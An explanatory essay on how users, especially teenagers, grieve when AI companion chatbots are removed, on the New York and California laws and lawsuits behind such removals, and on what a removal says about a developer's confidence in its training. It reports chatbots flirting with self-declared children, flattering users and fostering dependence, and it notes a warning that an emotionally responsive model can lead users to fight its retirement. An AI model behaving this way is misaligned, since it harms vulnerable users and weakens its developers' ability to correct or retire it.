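*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that several users described Character.AI's November 2025 ban on minors as "absolute hell". The researchers, who consider the ban a much-needed protection, collected posts from five Reddit communities in early January 2026, about six weeks after it took effect. They read about 800 posts on the end of relationships with chatbots, including endings that users chose. The posts show that losing access was very painful for some teenagers, but not how many felt this way or how long the pain lasted.

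Researchers know more about earlier removals, which mostly affected adults. In February 2023, the AI companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay after action by Italy's data protection authority (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Companions Disappear*). Users could still talk to their companions, but many found them cold and called them "lobotomized", and some mourned them as if they had died.

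*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes two studies of this grief. In the first, researchers compared Reddit posts about Replika's change with posts about ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5, and found more sadness and more signs of poor mental health among the Replika users. In the second, Replika users said they would expect to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a beloved pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing it than by losing other products, which suggests that they distinguished grief from ordinary annoyance.

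OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice, first in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o away from most ChatGPT users. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts with that hashtag from nine days in August. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it as a tool, often for work. One user wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they represent a vocal group and not ChatGPT users in general.

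Lai also found that people objected to having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to complain about users' rights (28% versus 15%), but they were not clearly more likely to express grief. Consulting users might therefore reduce their anger without making the loss much easier to bear.

The final retirement took effect about six months later, in February 2026. OpenAI had announced it on January 29, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users again called the newer models "cold" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models. The comparison did not support the idea that the newer models had lost their empathy. If that is right, users may have missed a familiar manner and a shared history, which an equally empathetic successor could not replace.

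*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a common pattern in 30 changes or closures at 19 services between February 2023 and May 2026. The researchers compared the language of Reddit posts before and after each event, using other communities to account for wider changes in mood. Immediately after an event, users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts. Several of these reactions were stronger when the company had removed or sharply restricted the features that sustained users' relationships with the AI.

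The selection of events probably makes removals look worse than they usually are. Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost their companion entirely or there was a record of users reacting badly. An unpopular change may also draw upset people to Reddit, which would make a community's posts gloomier even if nobody's health had changed. Still, a rise in suicidal expression is serious enough that a company should prepare for it before removing a companion.

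### Two readings of the distress

These reactions can support opposite conclusions about removal. One is that the company has hurt people by taking away something they valued, and the strength of their grief shows how much they valued it. Other people may make the hurt worse by not taking the grief seriously. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) calls this "disenfranchised" grief, meaning grief that others discourage people from expressing.

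On the other reading, the distress shows that the attachment had become unhealthy, much as withdrawal symptoms can show dependence on a drug. Some users say so themselves. An interviewee in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) who recalled the shock of losing GPT-4o in August 2025 said of being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, "I am not blind. I see that I am." In the Drexel study, a teenager whose favorite characters had disappeared called the dependence very unhealthy but said the loss still hurt. One researcher has warned that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to fight its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety problem.

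Teenagers' lives several months after losing access would be better evidence than their distress in the first few weeks, which can't distinguish between the two readings because people grieve for good relationships as well as bad ones. If they then slept better, saw more of their friends and rarely thought about the chatbot, that would support the second reading. If they were lonelier and had found no other support, that would support the first. Lai's posts cover only nine days, and Do and colleagues tracked communities instead of individuals, so neither study provides this evidence.

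Even if the second reading is correct, users' pain still matters. The most dependent users may benefit most from stopping, but they may also be in the greatest danger just after a cut-off. A company that removes a feature for their sake therefore has to consider how to remove it.

### Notice and a gradual end

Advance notice seems to help. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when warned before an immersive AI conversation ended, especially if they were strongly attached. But losing one experimental conversation is a much smaller event than losing a companion of many months.

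Character.AI phased out minors' chats over nearly four weeks. It is unclear from users' reactions whether this helped, because there is no similar group who lost access overnight to compare them with. A slower ending also prolongs any harm the product causes.

As an invented example, suppose that a chatbot does a teenager two more units of harm than good each month, and that losing it overnight would cause six units of distress. It would then take three months for the harm avoided by a sudden cut-off to equal the distress it caused. If a gradual ending halved the distress to three units, a one-month wind-down would cause five units of harm in total, including the extra month of use, which is better than a sudden end. A two-month wind-down would cause seven, which is worse. If the chatbot did the teenager more good than harm, removing it would leave them worse off, and even a perfect wind-down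 would only reduce the distress.

A company can avoid some of this distress by closing the feature first to new teenage users, who have no companion to lose.

Researchers disagree about how final an ending should feel. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought they could get a companion back often kept trying to repair it, while those who saw the loss as permanent were more likely to accept it and move on. Users who chose to leave also seemed to find more closure, although they may already have been readier to leave. The team recommends clear endings, but Afsaneh Razi, who led the Drexel research, wants ways for users to leave on their own terms "without a sense of abruptness or finality", according to Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*.

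The two recommendations suit different situations. A teenager who is trying to cut down may find it easier to start if the decision isn't permanent. But when a company has already decided to close a feature, vagueness about its return could keep users waiting. Meta's open-ended "pause" of its characters carries this risk, and OpenAI's quick restoration of GPT-4o may have encouraged users to hope that protest would save it again.

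### Saved chats and human help

Letting users export their chats protects them from losing their work. This matters most to teenagers who used the chatbot to write, because they can keep their stories after the service closes. Exports do less for someone who misses a companion. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi report that one user thought they could recreate a character on another service, but that it would not feel like the same character.

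In China, national rules that took effect on July 15, 2026 ban virtual partners and relatives for minors and regulate how companion services handle notice of closure and copying of data. Several large services restricted or retired user-created characters, with different notice periods and export arrangements. Yuan and colleagues studied 89 posts about these changes, and more than 3,400 comments and replies, on the Chinese social network RedNote. Users found that keeping their records did not necessarily bring back shared memories or the familiar way of talking. Some tried to rebuild companions on their own computers, which took equipment and skills that many people lack.

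Saved chats can prolong the distress. One person in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept loading old conversations into a chatbot, watching the companion fail again, and described being "addicted" to a "cyclical sequence of pain." A company could reduce this risk by offering exported chats as a keepsake rather than a way to revive the character, but users would still decide what to do with them.

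Do and colleagues found that reactions tended to be worse when companies gave users less support during the change. Support here includes data export and continued access to an older version, so the result doesn't show which kind helps. None of these studies separately tested whether referring users to a counselor or helpline reduces the harm.

A referral is still sensible when removing access may put some users at risk of suicide, but it can't replace everything the chatbot provided. Some teenagers wrote on Reddit that they had turned to a chatbot because their parents were unavailable, their friends didn't know what to say, or professional help required permission and an appointment. A link to a counseling service won't help them much if they have to wait weeks to see someone.

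## What does the choice reveal about a developer's confidence in its training?

A company that removes access upsets some of its users and gives up some business. It could avoid both by making the chatbot safe, so an outsider might conclude that it doesn't know how. The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer that trusted its training to prevent the harm would keep the feature open, because it wants the users and the revenue.
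2. The developer closed the feature.
3. So the developer does not trust its training to prevent the harm.

Character.AI and Meta closed features to minors, but this does not necessarily show that they lacked confidence in their training. That conclusion depends on the doubtful claim that a confident developer would have kept the features open. It would do so only if training could prevent this kind of harm in time, the users were worth more to the company than the trouble they bring, and the law allowed them to stay.

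### Doubts that are not about training

Character.AI said that open-ended chat might be bad for teenagers even if its content controls worked perfectly. If that was the reason, the ban reflects doubt about the product and may have had little to do with training. The explanation also suited Character.AI, because the company could give it without admitting that its filters had failed. Reporters were still finding characters that flirted with users who said they were children, so the company probably had reason to doubt both the product and its training.

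A developer may also trust its training in the long run but not today. Anthropic's early block on biology questions in Fable 5 showed that the company did not trust the classifiers it had at launch, but it narrowed the block within weeks. A developer whose model needs another round of training may be in the same position.

### New York's twelve banned features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to minors. Despite the word "companion," it covers any generative AI system that people talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses," which appears to include ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. It exempts customer service bots, internal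 company tools, and research or technical assistants that cannot discuss other subjects.

Most of the twelve items concern what a chatbot writes. It must not suggest that it is human or has emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. It must not promote self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encourage secrecy or isolation, or produce sexually explicit material. The law also bans deceiving minors about the fact that the chatbot is a machine and putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails, and the attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship. A separate item limits memory by barring a chatbot from using health or other personal information that the user provided more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

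The ban also protects anyone whose age the company has not checked. Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, a company can rely on a user's stated age only if the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

A developer could obey most of this law without excluding anyone, by training its model never to do these things. But the law covers features that produce banned output "at any point" in an interaction, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a month to minors in New York and 99.9% of them comply. The other 1,000 could cost up to $25 million a month if a court counted each reply as a violation. The law does not define a violation, so a court might instead count users or features, which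 would make the total much smaller. Even so, a developer with well-founded confidence in its training might decide that closing the feature is safer.

The vague wording adds to the risk. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." A chatbot that tells a student "I think your second paragraph is stronger" has arguably given a personal opinion. *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an industry group's warning that teenagers could lose tutoring tools.

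Training can't solve the memory problem by itself, because the product's software controls which earlier conversations the model receives. New York's rule may also conflict with OpenAI's safety context, a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. Read literally, the rule forbids a chatbot from using what a teenager wrote about suicide last week.

Companies also have little time, as LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Enforcement begins just over nine weeks after signing. Retraining usually takes weeks or months, so some companies may switch features off in New York only to meet the deadline. If they do, outsiders will learn very little about their training from that choice.

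The law is a weaker explanation for the earlier cases. Character.AI's ban took effect 11 months before Hochul signed the law, and Meta announced its pause four days before the date on the bill's first printing.

### California and Congress

California's SB 243 is a more plausible explanation for Character.AI's ban, because the governor approved it on October 13, 2025, 16 days before the company's announcement. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires companies to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. When companies know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and send a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. None of this required Character.AI to close chat, so its decision to do so reveals more about its own judgment than mere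 compliance would have.

But companies also respond to laws they expect. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors in the week of the announcement. A company that closes a feature first can show legislators that it doesn't need a stricter rule.

California has since gone further with SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, including romantic roleplay and excessive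 flattery. That standard is more lenient toward imperfect models than New York's. A developer that had trained and tested its model carefully could defend an occasional bad reply in California, so it would have less reason to remove the feature.

| Measure | Status | Duties concerning minors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | In force from January 1, 2027 | Offer none of the twelve features | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
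| California SB 243 | Signed October 13, 2025 | Disclosures, break reminders and reasonable measures against sexual content | Injured people; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California SB 1119 | Signed September 10, 2026 | Reasonable measures against listed harms; risk assessments, audits and default time limits | Families can sue over some violations; audit findings go to the attorney general |
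| US Senate package | Approved in committee, August 2026 | Privacy safeguards and "family accounts" that let parents manage chatbot use | Not law |

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the federal package, but the House had passed a weaker version in June, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that another proposal, the SAFE KIDS Act, would create a federal framework for chatbot safety. The states are moving faster. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. A company facing that many possible rules might close a feature nationwide rather than build a different version for each state.

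### Lawsuits and the value of a teenage user

Lawsuits can make even a well-trained model too risky to offer to minors. Imagine a chatbot that earns $10 a year from each of a million minors, or $10 million a year. If keeping them brings a 5% chance each year of a lawsuit that costs $300 million, the expected cost is $15 million a year. The company would be better off without them, even if it believed that serious failures had become rare. An insurer could force the same decision by refusing to cover claims involving minors, but insurance terms are usually private, so outsiders can rarely check whether this happened.

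Character.AI may have earned little from minors, who held about a tenth of its US accounts and often have less money than adults to spend on subscriptions. If so, the company gave up less revenue than the public might assume, and its decision is weaker evidence that it doubted its training. Giving up a large and profitable group of users would more strongly suggest a serious worry, although that worry could still be about lawsuits rather than its training.

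A ban can also improve a company's reputation. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several families, told Bloomberg Government that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company "take responsibility in this manner." Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, compared the ban to the movie industry's age ratings and expected other companies to follow because of government investigations and public outcry. Her comparison suggests another innocent explanation, that a company may have intended its product for adults rather than failed to make it suitable for children.

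### What a fix admits in court

American courts have long faced a version of this question, such as whether non-slip mats laid after a customer falls prove that a store's floor was unsafe. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (Justia, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*), a plaintiff cannot use a later safety measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. Many states, including California, have similar rules.

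The committee that wrote the rule gave two reasons for it. First, it wrote in a note reproduced by the study site Crushendo that a later repair "is not in fact an admission," since people also take precautions after accidents that were nobody's fault. Second, a company might put off repairs if it expected them to count against it.

Rule 407 has exceptions. In Crushendo's version of the store example, the manager testifies that non-slip mats weren't feasible, so the customer can point to the new mats to contradict him. If OpenAI told a court that it could not have built a safer chatbot for teenagers in 2025, a family might be able to introduce ChatGPT for Teens as evidence that it could have.

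Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury, according to the committee notes in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). Character.AI's November 2025 ban would therefore be excluded as proof of fault in a case about a death in 2024. But the rule would not exclude the ban if a minor got past the age check and was harmed in January 2026, because the ban would already have been in place.

The rule protects both retraining and removal, so it gives a company no obvious reason to prefer either. It applies only to evidence in court, so journalists, parents and regulators are free to draw their own conclusions from a ban. But the committee's reasoning should make them cautious, because a careful company and a negligent one may respond to an accident in the same way.

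### How far removal should change an outsider's mind

Probability can show how much an outsider should learn from a removal. What matters is how much more likely the developer was to remove access if its training had failed than if it had worked. Let *F* mean that training failed, *W* that it worked and *R* that the developer removed access. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

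P(F | R) = P(R | F) × P(F) / [P(R | F) × P(F) + P(R | W) × P(W)]

Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that training is equally likely to have failed or worked. Suppose also that lawsuits and new laws are so threatening that the developer would remove access 90% of the time if training had failed and 60% of the time if it had worked. After seeing the removal, the outsider should raise the probability that training failed from 50% to only 60%, which is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30). If the developer faced little outside pressure and would have removed access only 10% of the time after successful training, the probability would rise to 90%.

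The table adds a developer that rarely removes the users in question because it depends heavily on them. The last column shows what an outsider should conclude if the developer keeps access open.

| Illustrative developer | Removes access if training failed | Removes access if training worked | Chance of failure, given removal | Chance of failure, given continued access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under strong outside pressure | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
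| Under little outside pressure | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Dependent on these users | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

Character.AI probably belongs near the top row, given the lawsuits, investigations and proposed ban it faced. But an outsider should end up above 60%, because reporters had found dangerous characters before the company removed access, which was a reason to start above 50%. Someone who started at 80% would reach about 86% after the removal. Most of that confidence would come from the reporters' evidence, and only about six points from the company's choice.

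The calculation also treats training as either working or failing, but a developer might trust its model in a ten-minute conversation about homework and distrust it in a romance that lasts six months. Character.AI closed only open-ended chat to minors, so its ban is evidence about that kind of chat in particular.

### The adults who keep access

Companies usually exclude minors and leave adults with the same model. Meetali Jain, the lawyer who criticized Character.AI's ban for leaving adults exposed, said it "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently." An age limit might even weaken those incentives, because harm to children attracts the most public anger and a company that no longer serves children has less to fear from leaving the design alone. Jain expects the next lawsuits to focus on adults, which would restore some of the pressure to change the design.

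Her objection also makes the choice harder to interpret. If Character.AI closed chat to teenagers because the model behaved badly, it left adults talking to the same model. The company may instead have considered the model good enough for adults but not for teenagers, in which case it needed to explain what made the difference.

In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, technology journalist Mike Elgan (2026) argues that the teen version is an admission of guilt. He says OpenAI knows which features cause addiction and attachment and how to turn them off, but leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. Elgan thinks OpenAI is able to make the product safe but unwilling to do so, whereas removal is usually taken as a sign that a developer doubts it can fix the behavior through training.

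Adults may reasonably want a romantic story or a direct answer to a homework problem, and may accept risks that a parent would refuse for a child. This is a good argument for allowing sexual content and violent fiction, where adults know what they are asking for, but a weaker one for allowing flattery and emotional dependence, because few people knowingly ask a chatbot to manipulate them. OpenAI could meet much of Elgan's objection by letting adults turn on the teen version's limits on romantic language and dependence while keeping the rest of the adult version.

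The evidence also contradicts part of Elgan's account. OpenAI's October 2025 retraining, which targeted emotional reliance among other risks, changed the default model for adults too. In Common Sense Media's test, ChatGPT's replies about friendship barely changed when the teen version arrived. If OpenAI could reliably stop ChatGPT from encouraging attachment, it apparently did not do so fully even for teenagers. Limited ability explains that result better than greed alone does, though both may have contributed.

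### Who should have to prove that a chatbot is safe?

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company can demonstrate that its protections work. Fowler reports that the group rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for kids and also asked OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version. Under this approach, removing access would mean only that OpenAI had not yet shown that its training worked, not that the training had failed. A drug likewise stays off the market until its maker has tested it.

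OpenAI would need to recognize teenagers to exclude them, but its age prediction missed the testers who said they were 13. An adults-only rule that relied on the same system would take the teen protections from honest teenagers and do little to exclude those who lied about their age. Fowler asks for faster identification or stronger age checks, and an adults-only ChatGPT would probably need both.

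Common Sense Media's policy paper treats age checks as partly a response to companies' reluctance to protect everyone. Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*, write that technology companies could make safer design choices for all users but typically resist because engagement is profitable. Jain and Elgan make a similar complaint, but Common Sense Media concludes, more practically, that if companies won't change the product for adults, the law should at least make them change it for children. The group helped develop the New York law, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, and its founder, Jim Steyer, called it the strongest such bill in the country.

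The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a policy think tank, opposes banning chatbots for all minors. In its report, Ambrose argues that legislators are copying social media rules that cut children off from useful tools without addressing the particular dangers. Ambrose recommends parental controls, standards for conversations about suicide and more research, and advises against making flattery a scapegoat. Ambrose gives qualified credit to the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz that would let parents set time limits and privacy settings. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that even this bill goes too far.

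If ITIF is right that bans often reflect moral panic, a company's decision to exclude minors may reveal more about politics than about its model. But ITIF's alternative, targeted safeguards, has to work in the conversations where a child is in danger. Someone who doubts that developers can train a model to respond well to a suicidal 14-year-old has little reason to prefer them to a ban. The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how much say parents should have, and partly about how often safeguards fail, which outsiders could measure.

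### What keeping access signals

OpenAI has kept teenagers on ChatGPT despite considerable pressure. Eight states sued it in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. In the calculation for a developer under strong pressure, continued access lowers the estimated chance that training failed from 50% to 20%, so it should count as substantial evidence of OpenAI's confidence.

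But OpenAI may belong in the bottom row of the table instead. Elgan notes that it has raised about $190 billion, which it must eventually return to investors. Teenagers who learn to use ChatGPT at school may become paying adults, so they could be worth far more to OpenAI than they spend today. OpenAI might therefore keep giving them access whether or not its training worked. xAI first responded to sexualized images by keeping the tool open to paying subscribers, which did not show that the tool was safe.

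A developer might also keep access open out of concern for users. OpenAI could believe that its model is imperfect but that excluded teenagers would lie about their age or move to a worse service. In that case, continued access would show confidence only that ChatGPT is better than the alternatives.

Keeping access is stronger evidence of a developer's confidence in its training when the developer also agrees to pay if it is wrong. OpenAI supported California's SB 1119, which exposes it to lawsuits, and praised the law for pairing strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools." This support is only limited evidence of confidence, because the law requires only reasonable measures and OpenAI may have backed it to avoid something stricter.

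### Disclosures that would say more

Outsiders would learn much more from a published test than from the decision to open or close a feature. For example, an independent test might fail 95% of badly trained models and only 5% of well-trained ones. An outsider who saw a feature removed and put the chance that the model was badly trained at 60% should raise it to about 97% if the model fails the test and lower it to about 7% if it passes.

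The most useful results would come from testing the closed feature in the consumer app and counting failures per conversation as well as per reply. The company should publish the results separately for adults' and minors' accounts. If the model fails equally often with both groups, the company has a training problem and has protected only one group from it. If failures are rare in both groups, the company probably closed the feature for another reason, such as user dependence or the law. The company should also publish how often the model refuses harmless requests.

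A company that calls a removal temporary should state what would end it. Neither Meta, for its AI characters, nor OpenAI, for adult mode, set a clear standard. A usable condition might be that fewer than one in 10,000 test conversations with a simulated 14-year-old turn romantic, including conversations that last for weeks. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need about 30,000 independent conversations with no failures, because the number required is roughly three divided by the target rate. Simulation makes a test of this size practical, though the simulated conversations may not resemble what real teenagers write.

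Companies could also describe what they tried before closing the feature and how well it worked, but legal caution may discourage them. Rule 407 does not define which measures it covers, and courts have interpreted it in different ways, so a company can't be sure that a frank account of its failures would stay out of a trial.

California will require some of this information. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made, and the state will publish the data. The count will be hard to interpret because companies don't have to report how many users needed a referral. From the same date, SB 1119 also requires companies to document a risk assessment before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, with a summary of any test results for each harm the law covers, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Independent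 auditors will check whether companies comply, but their reports will be confidential, according to *SB 1119* (2026) on GovBuddy, a legislative tracking site.
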